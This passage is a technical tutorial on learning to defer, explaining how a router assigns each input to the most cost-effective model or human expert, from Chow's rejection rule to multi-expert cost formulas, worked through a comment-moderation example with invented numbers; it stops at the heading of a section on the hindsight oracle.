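# Learning to defer: sending each input to the most cost-effective expert

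## What learning to defer is and where it came from

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that studies how to choose which of several models or people should answer each question. Each has its own price and pattern of mistakes. A learned rule sends each question to one of them based on its content. The aim is to keep the total cost low, counting both the price of the answers and the damage from wrong ones.

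A website may have to mark every comment as acceptable or abusive. A small model can do this for almost nothing, and it gets obvious insults and pleasantries right. A large language model costs more per comment but copes better with slang and irony. A human moderator costs the most, but can read the whole thread and may know that two regulars always trade insults. Sending every comment to the moderator is slow and expensive, while using only the small model lets too much abuse through. The site needs a rule that picks one of the three for each comment.

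The comment is the *input*, usually written x, and the correct mark is its *label*, y. A *classifier* is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. In this literature, an *expert* is any fixed source of answers that the rule can choose, so the small model and the moderator are both experts. The rule itself is the *router*, which looks at the comment and picks one expert before any expert has answered. The cost of a choice is usually a charge for a wrong answer plus a fee for consulting that expert, and a good router has a low average cost over all the comments the site can expect. The site builds its router from *training data*, which consists of past comments with their correct labels and a record of what the experts answered. Training adjusts the router's internal numbers until its choices on those past comments have a low cost.

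### From rejecting to deferring

The idea goes back to machines that read printed characters. In the 1950s C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked on reading numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. A read head turned each character into an electrical signal, which worn print or noise in the device could make ambiguous. Chow's 1957 paper let the machine reject a character instead of naming it. Each outcome had a weight, highest for a misreading, lowest for a correct reading and in between for a rejection, and the best machine had the lowest average weight. The weights could also differ between misreadings, since taking a four for an asterisk may do less harm than taking it for a nine. Chow's 1970 sequel reduces the rule to one line. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

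Suppose a correct reading has a loss of 0, a misreading a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of t. Let m be the probability, given the signal, that the machine's best guess is right. Guessing has an expected loss of 1 − m, so the machine should reject when m is below 1 − t. With t = 0.2, it reads a character only if it is at least 80% sure. If there are n possible characters, m is always at least 1/n, so the machine never rejects when t is above 1 − 1/n. Chow also showed that t is the rate at which extra rejections reduce errors. If t is lowered slightly from 0.2, the machine would have misread only about a fifth of the additional characters it rejects. Avoiding one error therefore takes about five more rejections, and this number grows as t falls, so removing the last few errors takes many rejections.

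Rejected characters went to a second scan or to a person. The rule doesn't depend on the accuracy of either, because every rejection has the same penalty t, whatever happens next.

*Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) keeps the fixed price for rejecting an input, such as the cost of further medical tests or of passing a caller to a human representative. Many earlier methods rejected an input when the classifier's own confidence was low. Cortes and colleagues instead train a separate rejection function alongside the classifier, because a simple classifier can be confident about inputs that should be rejected. In their illustration, the inputs lie on a line and the classifier can only split the line at a single point, so its confidence is the distance from that point. The inputs worth rejecting may be all those below some other point, and no threshold on distance from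 the split selects exactly those inputs.

A constant penalty for rejecting a case makes sense if whoever takes over the rejected cases does equally well on all of them, but people rarely do. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) included this variation in the training objective and called the result learning to defer. Their model either predicts or passes the case to an outside decision-maker, and the loss on a passed case is the decision-maker's loss on that case. They prove that learning with rejection is the special case in which the decision-maker has the same loss on every example, as an infallible one would.

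They illustrate the difference with skin cancer. With a fixed penalty for deferring, a model that is bad at spotting non-pigmented melanoma would pass those cases to a doctor, which adds errors if the doctor is even worse at them. If, to use invented numbers, the model gets 70 of every 100 such cases right and the doctor gets 60, Chow's rule with t = 0.2 passes on all 100, and errors rise from 30 to 40. Madras and colleagues apply the same reasoning to fairness, arguing that a less biased model should keep more of the cases from a group against which the decision-maker is biased. In their experiments, deferral made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both. They had to simulate the decision-makers because records of real decisions were hard to get, so the experiments are a better test of the method's logic than of how real doctors or judges make mistakes.

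Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, formulated the problem in a way that much later work has built on. They train a classifier and a *rejector*, which decides whether the classifier or the expert answers each input. If only errors count, the best rejector defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. This replaces Chow's fixed threshold of 1 − t with one that varies with the expert's accuracy on each input. If the cost of deferring is constant, the problem reduces to Chow's. Unlike Chow's rule, this approach needs the expert's answer as well as the correct label for each training example.

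### Several experts, and what is left to train

With one expert, the choice is whether the machine should answer or defer. In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, Verma, Barrejon and Nalisnick (2023) handled several experts by estimating the probability that each would label a given input correctly, and tested the method on galaxy, skin-lesion and hate-speech data. In *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) treated both people and larger, more expensive models as experts, each with its own cost. The website is in the same situation, except that it already has its models.

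Most of the work up to this point trains the classifier and the router at the same time, which is the *single-stage* setting. As Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) define it, the learner scores every label and every expert and picks the one with the highest score, so it either labels the input itself or defers to an expert. In the *two-stage* setting, the classifier already exists and is treated as one of the experts, so only the function that assigns inputs to experts is trained. Mao, Mohri and colleagues argued for this setting in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023), because retraining a large language model jointly with a router could take weeks or months.

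Joint training can help the classifier specialize in the inputs it will handle. Mozannar and Sontag describe a case with two groups of inputs, where the expert is perfect on the larger group and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. Trained alone, the classifier tries to fit both groups and is likely to separate the classes in neither. Trained together with the rejector, it leaves the larger group to the expert and fits its line to the smaller one. A two-stage system would have to keep the poorly fitted line. Mozannar and Sontag expect the benefit to be larger when data or model capacity is limited, which suggests that a team with big, well-trained models loses less by freezing them. The website can do little joint training, since it could retrain the small model but not the moderator or a language model that it rents from another company.

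### Cascades, ensembles and mixtures of experts

A router chooses an expert before any expert has answered. A *cascade* sends the input to a cheap expert first, then uses the answer to decide whether to send it to a more expensive one. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey of such systems for language models, makes the same distinction. On the website, the small model would label every comment, and some check on its answer would determine whether the comment also goes to the large model.

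The cascade has more information than the router, because a low-confidence answer from the small model is a sign that the comment is hard. Suppose the small model costs β₁ per comment and the large model costs β₂, and a share q of the comments ends up with the large model under either design. The router then costs (1 − q)β₁ + qβ₂ per comment and the cascade costs β₁ + qβ₂, a difference of qβ₁. This difference is negligible when the small model is nearly free, but it matters when the two fees are close. Hard comments also have to wait for two answers in the cascade. How much the extra information helps depends on how well the check can tell a good answer from a bad one.

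Routing and cascading can also be combined. In routing the initial choice is final, which *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) treats as a needless restriction. It proposes *cascade routing*, which picks the best next model at each step and can skip or reorder models. In its tests, this beat both routing and cascading. The two designs were never completely distinct. One version of Madras and colleagues' model decides whether to pass partly from its own predicted probability, so it has to run on every case. Strictly speaking, that makes it a short cascade, though the difference matters little if the model costs little enough to run.

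An *ensemble* asks every expert and combines the answers, for instance by majority vote. This incurs every expert's fee on every input, but it can be more accurate than any router over the same experts. If three experts are each right 80% of the time on every kind of input, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A router over the same three is right 80% of the time, because it uses only one expert's answer for each input. Real experts tend to make mistakes on the same hard inputs, which shrinks the ensemble's advantage. Verma and colleagues propose a method between the two, which picks a subset of the experts to consult when the system defers.

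In a *mixture of experts*, the "experts" are parts of one system. A gating component decides which parts handle an input, and training adjusts the gate and the parts together, so each part becomes good at the inputs it receives. Madras and colleagues adapted their model from this design, but noted that training cannot change one of their experts, the outside decision-maker. Mao and colleagues report, in their paper on principled approaches, that Verma's team showed an earlier mixture-of-experts method for deferring to several experts to be inconsistent, meaning that minimising its training loss need not produce the best router even with unlimited data.

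### When routing can pay

Routing can be worthwhile if the experts differ in price or are strong on different inputs, though neither difference is enough by itself. For language models, *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* notes that some queries do not need a large model's full capacity and that different tasks suit different models.

Suppose a router chooses between two experts, and a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1. Let d(x) be how much likelier the more expensive expert is to be right on input x, and let f be the difference between the two fees. The expensive expert is worth the extra fee when d(x) is larger than f, so routing is useful only if d(x) is above f on some inputs and below it on others. If the fees are equal, f is zero, and each expert must be better than the other on some inputs. If the fees differ, the cheaper expert need not be better on any input.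 If d(x) is the same for every input, the router has no reason to switch between experts. For example, with a fee difference of 0.05 and a constant advantage of 0.10, it should always use the expensive expert.

The router must also recognise the relevant inputs when they arrive. This is harder with people than with models, because a person may use information the router doesn't have, as the moderator does with the rest of the thread. Mozannar and Sontag think the hard part is deciding when to defer without that information.

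The theory also mostly assumes that conditions after deployment will resemble those in the training data. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists this among its limitations. Its analysis assumes labelled examples with every expert's answer recorded, and it compares routers on a fixed mix of inputs. This setting doesn't cover a moderator who is off sick or a language model whose vendor updates it without notice.

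## Choosing the experts and setting a cost for each

Before collecting any data, a team building a router has to decide which sources of answers the router can choose from and what each choice costs. Training can only find the lowest-cost option given that list and those costs, so a mistake in either affects everything that follows.

### What counts as one expert

Any change that alters an expert's answers makes it a different expert. For a language model, that includes changes to the prompt, the tools it can use, and settings such as how randomly it chooses words. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) likewise treats a model with its prompts and settings as one configuration when comparing models. Three models with two prompts each make six experts, and the team needs a separate performance record for each.

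*The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the online retailer Wayfair, lists one model as two experts. Its router helps decide whether a photo can serve as a product's main image. It chooses among Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with "thinking" (text that the model writes before it answers) switched off, the same model with thinking on, and a human reviewer. The model was right on 68.0% of the 1,405 test images without thinking and on 69.3% with it. At least one of the two settings was right on 79.1%, so they often failed on different images, though some of this disagreement may be chance, as two runs of the same setting can also differ on a hard image. A router choosing only between the two settings reached just 69.5%, which suggests that it could rarely tell in advance which one would be right. Listing both was still useful, because the router used 56% fewer reasoning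 tokens (words or pieces of words) than thinking every time.

Human experts also need to be defined carefully. If the website from the previous section can send a comment to a particular moderator, each moderator is a separate expert. If comments go to whoever is free, the whole pool is one expert, and its accuracy is an average over the people on shift.

### Beyond one answer used as it is

Normally the router picks one expert and the system uses that expert's answer unchanged. Researchers have relaxed this in several ways.

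*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the router choose an expert together with a source of information, such as retrieved passages for a language model or extra transaction details for a fraud detector. The router makes both choices before seeing what the source contains. The cost is the expert's error when using that source, plus a fee for the expert and a fee for the source. A source is worth its fee only if it reduces the chosen expert's expected error by more than that fee, so the same source can be worth using with one expert but not another. On the website, for example, the rest of the thread might help the large model a lot and the small model hardly at all.

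Montreuil and colleagues tested this on FEVER, a collection of factual claims to verify, with three models and five retrieval options (four ways of retrieving passages, plus retrieving nothing), which makes 15 combinations. They show that listing all 15 as separate experts is sound in principle, but a team would have to run many retrievals to learn how good each combination is.

The router can also consult several experts about the same input. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) has the router pick the k options with the lowest expected costs and defines the loss as the sum of those costs. This sum can be a poor measure of how accurate the experts are when they vote. For the three independent experts in the previous section's ensemble, the sum is 0.6 errors per input, about six times the error rate of their majority vote. The selection rule also ignores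 whether the chosen experts tend to make the same mistakes.

The same paper also lets k vary from one input to the next, using a loss that adds the error of the combined answer to the fees of all the experts consulted. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, majority voting with a variable k reached 95.53% accuracy at an average fee of 0.192, while the best fixed k reached 94.7% at 0.199.

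A third option is to correct the answer after buying it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that follows daily changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Suppose its forecasts are 2 degrees too high on average, and subtracting 2 degrees from each leaves an average squared error of 1. Without the correction, the average squared error is 4 + 1 = 5. If the free in-house forecast has an average squared error of 3 and the weather model's fee is 0.5, the raw forecast isn't worth buying but the corrected one is.

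In Montreuil and colleagues' method, the system chooses an expert and decides how to correct the expert's answer before seeing it. On weather data from Jena, the method had a lower total cost than seven methods that used answers unchanged, at each of six fee levels. At the lowest fee, its cost was 3.71, against 4.02 for the best alternative. At 50 times that fee, it bought almost no answers, and the gap shrank to less than 0.01. The advantage seems to come mainly from the correction, since the best of the other routers did equally well on three of the four data sets when given the same correction method.

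### The cost formula

With one expert per input and no correction, the usual cost of letting expert j handle input x, when the right answer is y, is

c_j(x, y) = α_j · 1[expert j is wrong on x] + β_j

The term 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. α_j is the charge for a wrong answer, and β_j is the fee, which the site pays whether the answer is right or wrong.

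Mao and colleagues note in their two-stage paper that α_j is typically one or zero. Setting it to one makes a wrong answer the unit of cost. Setting it to zero leaves only the fee, so an expert's mistakes don't affect its cost, as in Chow's rule.

A wrong label usually does the same harm whichever expert produced it, so α should normally be the same for every expert. But the harm can depend on the kind of mistake. Because the cost is a function of x and y, the site could assign a higher cost to leaving a threat online than to deleting a joke.

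The website is our running example, with invented numbers. A wrong label costs the site $2. The small model is free, the large model costs $0.04 per comment and the moderator costs $0.40 per comment. Dividing these fees by $2 gives β = 0, 0.02 and 0.20 respectively, with α = 1 for all three experts. The comments are of three kinds: easy ones, technical ones with many specialist terms, and ambiguous ones whose meaning depends on the rest of the thread.

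| | Share of comments | Small model | Large model | Moderator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easy comments | 60% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy on technical comments | 30% | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy on ambiguous comments | 10% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Fee β | | 0 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The large model costs 0.02 when it is right and 1.02 when it is wrong, while the moderator costs 0.20 and 1.20. The moderator is more accurate than the large model on ambiguous comments but less accurate on technical ones, so the most expensive expert isn't always the most accurate. The cheapest expert for each kind of comment is the one with the lowest expected cost, calculated in the next section.

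### Putting money, delay and labour into one unit

The formula works only if the fee and the error charge are in the same unit. Zellinger and Thomson put everything into dollars. Their *price of error* is the most an organisation would pay to avoid one wrong answer, and their *price of latency* is the most it would pay to get an answer one second sooner. They suggest that a hospital using language models to take notes might price an error above $100 and a minute's delay at $1. For an online shop's search box, an error might cost $1, but every tenth of a second matters because slow pages drive customers away.

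With these prices, the fee for an expert is

β_j = (money paid + price of delay × delay + wage × working time) / price of error

The moderator's $0.40 is one minute of work at $24 an hour. If comments also waited 20 minutes in a queue, and each minute of delay cost the site $0.01, the total would rise to $0.60 and the fee would rise from 0.20 to 0.30. The running example ignores delay.

The cost assigned to delay can change which expert is most cost-effective. Zellinger and Thomson compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with ordinary models on hard mathematics questions. When delay had no cost, the reasoning models were the better choice once an error cost more than $0.01. When delay cost $10 per minute, that threshold rose to $10. At the website's $2 per error, the choice would depend on the cost the site assigns to delay.

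The price of an error is usually the hardest number to find. Zellinger and Thomson estimate it for medical diagnosis from American malpractice suits. They take the average payout as $500,000 and assume that two-thirds of suits follow a real error, that one diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a suit, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The chance that a wrong diagnosis leads to a suit is then (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100), or about 1 in 1,500, which makes the price of an error about $333. The same passage also gives a price of about $1,000, so the estimate is accurate only to within a factor of a few. It also leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so it is closer to what an error costs the doctor than to what it costs society. Zellinger and Thomson recommend trying a range of prices, since the best choice often stays the same over a wide range.

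The fee can also include other costs. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a framework for comparing language models economically, lists queueing time, start-up delays and a share of fixed costs such as training and hardware. Fixed costs are useful for deciding whether to own a model, but including them in the fee can lead to worse choices when a router handles one comment at a time. If the site pays for its server anyway, adding part of that bill to the small model's fee would send some comments to the rented model and raise total spending. The small model's fee in the running example is therefore zero.

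### Fees that depend on the input

A fixed fee is a simplification, because long inputs and long answers cost more. Providers of language models charge per token. In the accounting of *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a call with f fresh input tokens, k cached input tokens (text that the provider has recently processed and bills at a discount), o tokens of visible answer and r reasoning tokens costs

p_in · f + p_cache · k + p_out · (o + r)

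where the p's are the prices per token. This matched the logged bill for all 106,662 successful calls that the paper checked. For prompts above 200,000 tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview costs $4.00 per million fresh tokens, $0.40 per million cached tokens and $18.00 per million output tokens. A call with 50,000 fresh tokens, 200,000 cached ones and 2,000 output tokens therefore costs $0.20 + $0.08 + $0.036, or about $0.32. With errors at $2, that is a fee of 0.16.

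Prices vary widely between models. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists $30.00 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 and $0.50 for Grok-4.1-Fast, as of September 24, 2026. But a low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill, because some models use many more tokens. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites earlier work in which the model with the lower listed price turned out more expensive in about a third of 336 comparisons. *Switchcraft* (2026), a router for models that call software tools, reports that GPT-5-nano, despite its very low listed price, used reasoning tokens on 86% of queries, with an average of 206 per query. GPT-5.3-chat used them on only 12%, with an average of 9. Qwen-3.5-9B split the same text into about twice as many input tokens as the GPT models did. Switchcraft therefore bases each model's fee on the tokens that model actually used on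 past queries.

*The Price of Thinking* also found that requests explicitly asking for high effort cost $0.0103 more per call than requests that left the effort setting out, and were right 1.33 percentage points more often. That gain is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, high effort is worth the extra cost when an error costs more than 0.0103 / 0.0133, or about $0.78. An error costs the website $2, so its operators would want to test high effort on more data before deciding whether to add the high-effort version as another expert.

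The site learns the exact bill only after the answer arrives, but the router minimises an average cost, so a good estimate of the expected fee for each input is enough. A person's fee can also vary. If a comment sits in a long thread that takes three minutes to read, the moderator's fee is 0.60 instead of 0.20.

The fee can depend on the time of day. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows for changes in fees and accuracy by including current conditions in the input. For example, the site could record how many hours the moderator has already worked. If overtime pays 50% more, the fee rises from 0.20 to 0.30 after the eighth hour. The moderator's accuracy may fall at the same time, but the router can learn this only if the training data include decisions by tired moderators.

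### Rescaling costs without changing the choice

Many training methods give expert j a weight of 1 − c_j, so that experts with lower costs count for more. This weight is negative when a cost is above 1, and a wrong answer from the moderator costs 1.20. The obvious remedy is to shrink the costs to between 0 and 1.

Dang and colleagues rescale each expert's costs separately, dividing expert j's costs by α_j + β_j whenever that sum is above 1. This keeps every cost at or below 1 but puts the experts' costs on different scales. Suppose α = 1 for both experts, A is wrong 30% of the time and has no fee, and B is wrong 12% of the time and has a fee of β = 0.20. The expected cost is 0.30 for A and 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32 for B, so A is the better choice. Separate rescaling leaves A at 0.30 but divides B's cost by 1.2, giving about 0.27, which makes B look better.

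The division reduces B's charge for a wrong answer from 1 to 0.83 and its fee from 0.20 to 0.17, so the same mistake counts for less when B makes it. If A is free with error rate a, and B has error rate b and fee β, the division changes the choice from A to B whenever b + β lies between a and a(1 + β), which is between 0.30 and 0.36 in this example. In the running example, the gaps between experts are too wide for separate rescaling to change the best choice for any kind of comment, so a team could rescale separately there without noticing the error.

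Dividing every cost by the same number doesn't change which expert has the lowest cost. Dividing both by 1.2 gives A a cost of 0.25 and B a cost of 0.267, so A is still chosen. In their work on information sources, Montreuil and colleagues avoid the division by picking one number C that is at least as large as every possible cost and using C − c_j as the weight. For the website, C = 1.20 would work. The guarantees in Dang and colleagues' paper apply to the costs after rescaling, so a team that has measured its real prices should first put them all on one scale.

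### Measured fees and tuned fees

Researchers often choose the fees themselves instead of using real prices. In their two-stage paper, Mao and colleagues tested a small network that could defer to three larger ones. They set the fees at 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 on SVHN, a benchmark of street photographs of house numbers, and at 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34 on CIFAR-10. They explain that a fee close to the misclassification loss balances accuracy against the amount of deferral. The small network was wrong on about 9% of the SVHN images and 29% of the CIFAR-10 images, so the lowest fee on each benchmark was close to the network's error rate.

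If an error cost $2, a fee of 0.30 would mean paying $0.60 for a slightly larger network to classify one tiny photo, which is more than the moderator charges for a comment. The fees in these experiments served to control how often the system defers. With three experts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.6% to 77.7% without fees, but only to 72.4% with them.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that people typically choose the cost function by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that does best on data held back from training. They leave a more principled method for future work. Cross-validation is reasonable if the fee is just a setting to tune, but it makes little sense if the site really pays the fee. Choosing the fee that gives the highest accuracy would favour a fee of zero, as the CIFAR-10 results show. Choosing the fee that gives the lowest total cost would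 also favour zero, because lowering the fee lowers the total. A fee that the site really pays has to be set from what the expert charges or earns, as shown on a bill or payslip.

Tuning the fee can still help when data are limited, because a router trained with a different fee may happen to work better. A team can train several routers with different fees and keep the cheapest, and the comparison is fair as long as all of them are measured at the real fee. Tuning also makes sense if the team has a fixed budget instead of a price. Zellinger and Thomson prove that, under certain technical conditions, any set of prices corresponds to a set of limits on errors and delays, and vice versa. A fee that keeps spending within the budget is then a real price for that team. A moderator who has time for only 200 comments a day calls for a similar extra charge, which a later section covers.

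### Numbers and free text

When the answer is a number, such as a temperature or a house price, a prediction is almost never exactly right, so the cost has to depend on how far off it is. *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) replaces the error term with a loss, such as the squared difference between the prediction and the true value, and adds a fee as before.

With squared error as the loss, the fee is in squared units, which makes it harder to judge. The experiments used fees of 4, 8 and 12 on three data sets. On the aircraft wing noise data, the simple model had an average squared error of about 23, so a fee of 12 was about half that. On the concrete strength data, the error was about 120, so the same fee was only a tenth. A team with real prices should first work out what a given error costs in money. If the harm grows in proportion to the size of the error,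 the absolute difference is a better loss than the square, which treats an error of 10 as a hundred times as bad as an error of 1.

Some tasks need both a label and a number. In object detection, for example, a system names an object and marks where it is in the picture. *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning* (Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) adds the expert's fee to a weighted sum of the two errors. The team has to choose the weights, which set how many units of misplacement are as bad as one wrong name.

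A written answer may not be simply right or wrong. Zellinger and Thomson assume some procedure that marks each answer as satisfactory or not, possibly by comparing it with a reference answer, and they charge the price of error for each unsatisfactory one. A graded score also works. In the paper on information sources, Montreuil and colleagues allow any loss with an upper limit, so an answer that scores 7 out of 10 could have a loss of 0.3.

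Even random grading mistakes matter. Suppose A and B again have error rates of 0.30 and 0.12, and the grader misjudges 10% of answers, both right and wrong. A's measured error rate is 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.34, and B's is 0.196. The gap between them shrinks from 0.18 to 0.144, while the fees stay the same. With a fee of 0.16 for B, the site should choose B, but A has the lower measured cost. A noisy grader makes cheap, less accurate experts look better than they are compared with expensive, more accurate ones.

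### When people disagree about the right answer

All of this assumes that there is a right answer to compare with. Dang and colleagues state that an expert's reliability is only meaningful relative to "a consistent source of truth." For many tasks, that source is a person's opinion, and people disagree.

Wayfair rejects an image if it fails any of 11 rules. Some of the rules are objective, such as the ban on text over the picture, and others are matters of judgment, such as whether the product is the main focus. Lyu and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth and count every image sent to a reviewer as correct. Their full router reached 82.8% accuracy while sending 21.7% of the images to people. If the reviewers were right only 90% of the time, accuracy would be about 80.6%. The reported savings also count only reasoning tokens, not the reviewers' wages. A router that used these numbers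 as costs would send every image to people, because it would treat them as free and always correct.

The running example avoids this by giving the moderator an accuracy below 1 and a fee. But an accuracy of 0.95 on ambiguous comments assumes that something other than the moderator's own opinion determines the correct label, such as a panel that reads the whole thread and discusses it. Panels are expensive, so a site might use one to label a few hundred comments and estimate each expert's accuracy from those.

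The site can also accept that some comments have no single right label, ask several people about each comment, and set each answer's error charge to the share who disagree with it. If three out of five people call a comment abusive, the error charge is 0.4 for "abusive" and 0.6 for "acceptable". The cost formula stays the same, since this amounts to drawing the true answer at random from the five opinions. No expert's error charge on this comment can be below 0.4, and a better answer saves at most 0.2. The moderator's fee is also 0.2, so sending the comment to the moderator can never save the site money.

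If the moderator is one of the five, the site should leave out that moderator's vote when scoring them, so that they don't get credit for agreeing with themselves. In the example, a moderator who voted "acceptable" would have a charge of 0.6 with their own vote included and 0.75 without it.

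## The deferral loss and the best possible router

The cost function assigns a cost to each pairing of a comment with an expert. To compare two routers, the site needs one number for each, usually the average cost of the experts that router picks. The best possible router is the one that minimizes this average.

### From one comment to all of them

For a router r, Mao and colleagues define the two-stage deferral loss on an input x with true answer y as

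L(r, x, y) = Σ_j c_j(x, y) · 1[r(x) = j]

Here r(x) is the expert the router picks for x. In the sum, 1[r(x) = j] is zero for every expert j except the chosen one, so the loss is just the chosen expert's cost. If the router sends a comment to the moderator, the answers the two models would have given don't affect the loss.

The expected deferral loss is the average of this over D, the distribution of inputs and true answers:

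R(r) = E[L(r, x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from D

For the website, D describes the comments people will post and their correct labels. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same loss and lets one input have several possible labels, which covers comments on which reasonable people disagree. A real site has a sample of past comments rather than D itself, so it can only estimate R(r). In the running example, we can calculate R(r) exactly because the table of shares and accuracies contains all we need to know about D.

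### Deriving the best router

The average over D can be taken in two steps: first over the possible true answers for a given input, then over the inputs. Write C_j(x) for the expected cost of expert j on input x, that is, C_j(x) = E[c_j(x, y) | x]. Once x is fixed, the router's choice is fixed too, so

R(r) = E_x[C_{r(x)}(x)]

At any input, no router can do better than the smallest of the numbers C_1(x), C_2(x) and so on. A router that picks the expert with the smallest number reaches that minimum, and its choice on one input doesn't limit its choice on another. Picking the minimum everywhere therefore gives the lowest possible average:

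r*(x) = the j with the smallest E[c_j(x, y) | x]

This is the Bayes-optimal router. Montreuil and colleagues use the same argument for a router that picks an expert together with a source of information. The argument works there because each input's loss comes only from the pair used for it. It fails if the choice on one input limits the choices on others, for example when a moderator has time for only 200 comments a day.

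With the usual cost formula, C_j(x) is α_j times the probability that expert j is wrong on x, plus the fee β_j. If all the fees are zero and all the α_j are equal, the router should pick the expert most likely to be right. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* works through this case. People and many language models can answer the same input differently each time, so for them the probability also averages over their possible answers. If two experts tie for the lowest C_j(x), the router can pick either without changing the average loss.

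### The website's best router

To apply the rule to the website, assume that the router can tell which of the three kinds a comment belongs to, and nothing more. Adding each expert's error rate to its fee gives the expected costs:

| | Share of comments | Small model | Large model | Moderator | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.21 | Small model |
| Technical | 30% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.30 | Large model |
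| Ambiguous | 10% | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.25 | Moderator |
| All comments | 100% | 0.152 | 0.081 | 0.241 | 0.058 with the best router |

The best router's average cost is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.058, or about $0.12 per comment. Errors account for 0.032 of the 0.058, and fees for the other 0.026. The best single expert, the large model, has an average cost of 0.081, so the router saves $460 a day on 10,000 comments.

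The router is wrong on 3.2% of comments. The moderator, who is the most expensive expert, would be wrong on 4.1% working alone, because the moderator is weaker than the large model on technical comments. The router's fees are also about an eighth of the moderator's. Sending easy comments to the large model would cut the router's error rate to 2.6%, but this would add 0.02 in fees per easy comment and save only 0.01 in errors.

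The moderator is worth using on ambiguous comments as long as the fee is below 0.42 − 0.05 = 0.37, or $0.74. At $24 an hour, that buys 1 minute and 51 seconds of the moderator's time. An ambiguous comment in a thread that takes three minutes to read should therefore go to the large model, even though that model gets 40% of ambiguous comments wrong.

The site can also check how much the best router's choices depend on its guess that an error costs $2. On ambiguous comments, the moderator costs $0.36 more than the large model and avoids 0.35 errors, so the moderator is the better choice if an error costs more than about $1.03. On easy comments, the large model costs $0.04 more than the small one and avoids 0.01 errors, so it is the better choice only if an error costs more than $4. The best router therefore makes the same choices for any error cost between about $1.03 and $4.

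Some teams have a fixed budget instead of a price for errors. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (Jitkrittum, Narasimhan et al., 2025) shows that the best router then picks the expert that minimizes expected loss plus λ times the fee, where the budget determines λ. Setting λ = 1 gives the website's rule, under which fees average $0.052 per comment. If the site could afford only $0.02 per comment, λ would have to rise to about 1.9. At that point the large model and the moderator tie on ambiguous comments, and the site could afford to send only about one in nine of them to the moderator.

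### Chow's rule as a special case

If the only options are a classifier with no fee and a rejection that always costs t, picking the one with the lower expected cost gives Chow's rule. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which t can vary with the input.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) starts from deferral. With a fixed classifier and one expert, the best rule defers when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the fee. Dropping the expert's loss from this comparison, and so ignoring the expert's mistakes, gives Chow's rule with t equal to the fee.

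If the website had only the small model and the moderator, Chow's rule with t = 0.20 would send all the technical comments to the moderator, apparently reducing the expected loss by 0.10 on each. But counting the moderator's mistakes, the expected loss on these comments is 0.30 with either expert, so deferring doesn't reduce it.

*R2V Agent* (Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) still uses this shortcut. Its router decides, at each step of a task, whether a small language model should continue or a larger one should take over. The threshold for switching is the difference between the two models' fees divided by the penalty for a failure, and the loss includes no penalty for failures of the larger model. This omission does little harm if the larger model rarely fails, as on the paper's household-task benchmark, where it succeeded 98.2% of the time.

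### Why the loss is an average

The router must choose using only x, before anyone has answered. The loss on a single comment depends on who turns out to be right, so the router can only minimise the average loss over comments with the same x.

If the large model labels 100 ambiguous comments, 60 cost 0.02 each and 40 cost 1.02 each, for a total of 42. If the moderator labels the same comments, 95 cost 0.20 each and 5 cost 1.20 each, for a total of 25. The moderator costs more on the 60 comments that the large model would have labeled correctly, but sending them to the moderator is still the right decision because the router cannot distinguish them from the other 40.

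Average cost is a suitable measure here because the site makes many small decisions and pays the total. If mistakes on different comments are independent, the best router's total cost for 10,000 comments has an expected value of $1,160 and a standard deviation of about $38. The average is less suitable if mistakes come in clusters. For example, an update that breaks the large model could make it wrong on every technical comment for a day, and that day would cost far more than $1,160.

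Using the average also keeps the derivation above short. The average cost over all comments is the average of the averages for each kind, so minimising the average cost for each kind separately minimises the overall average. Other ways of summarising costs don't have this property.

### The hindsight oracle

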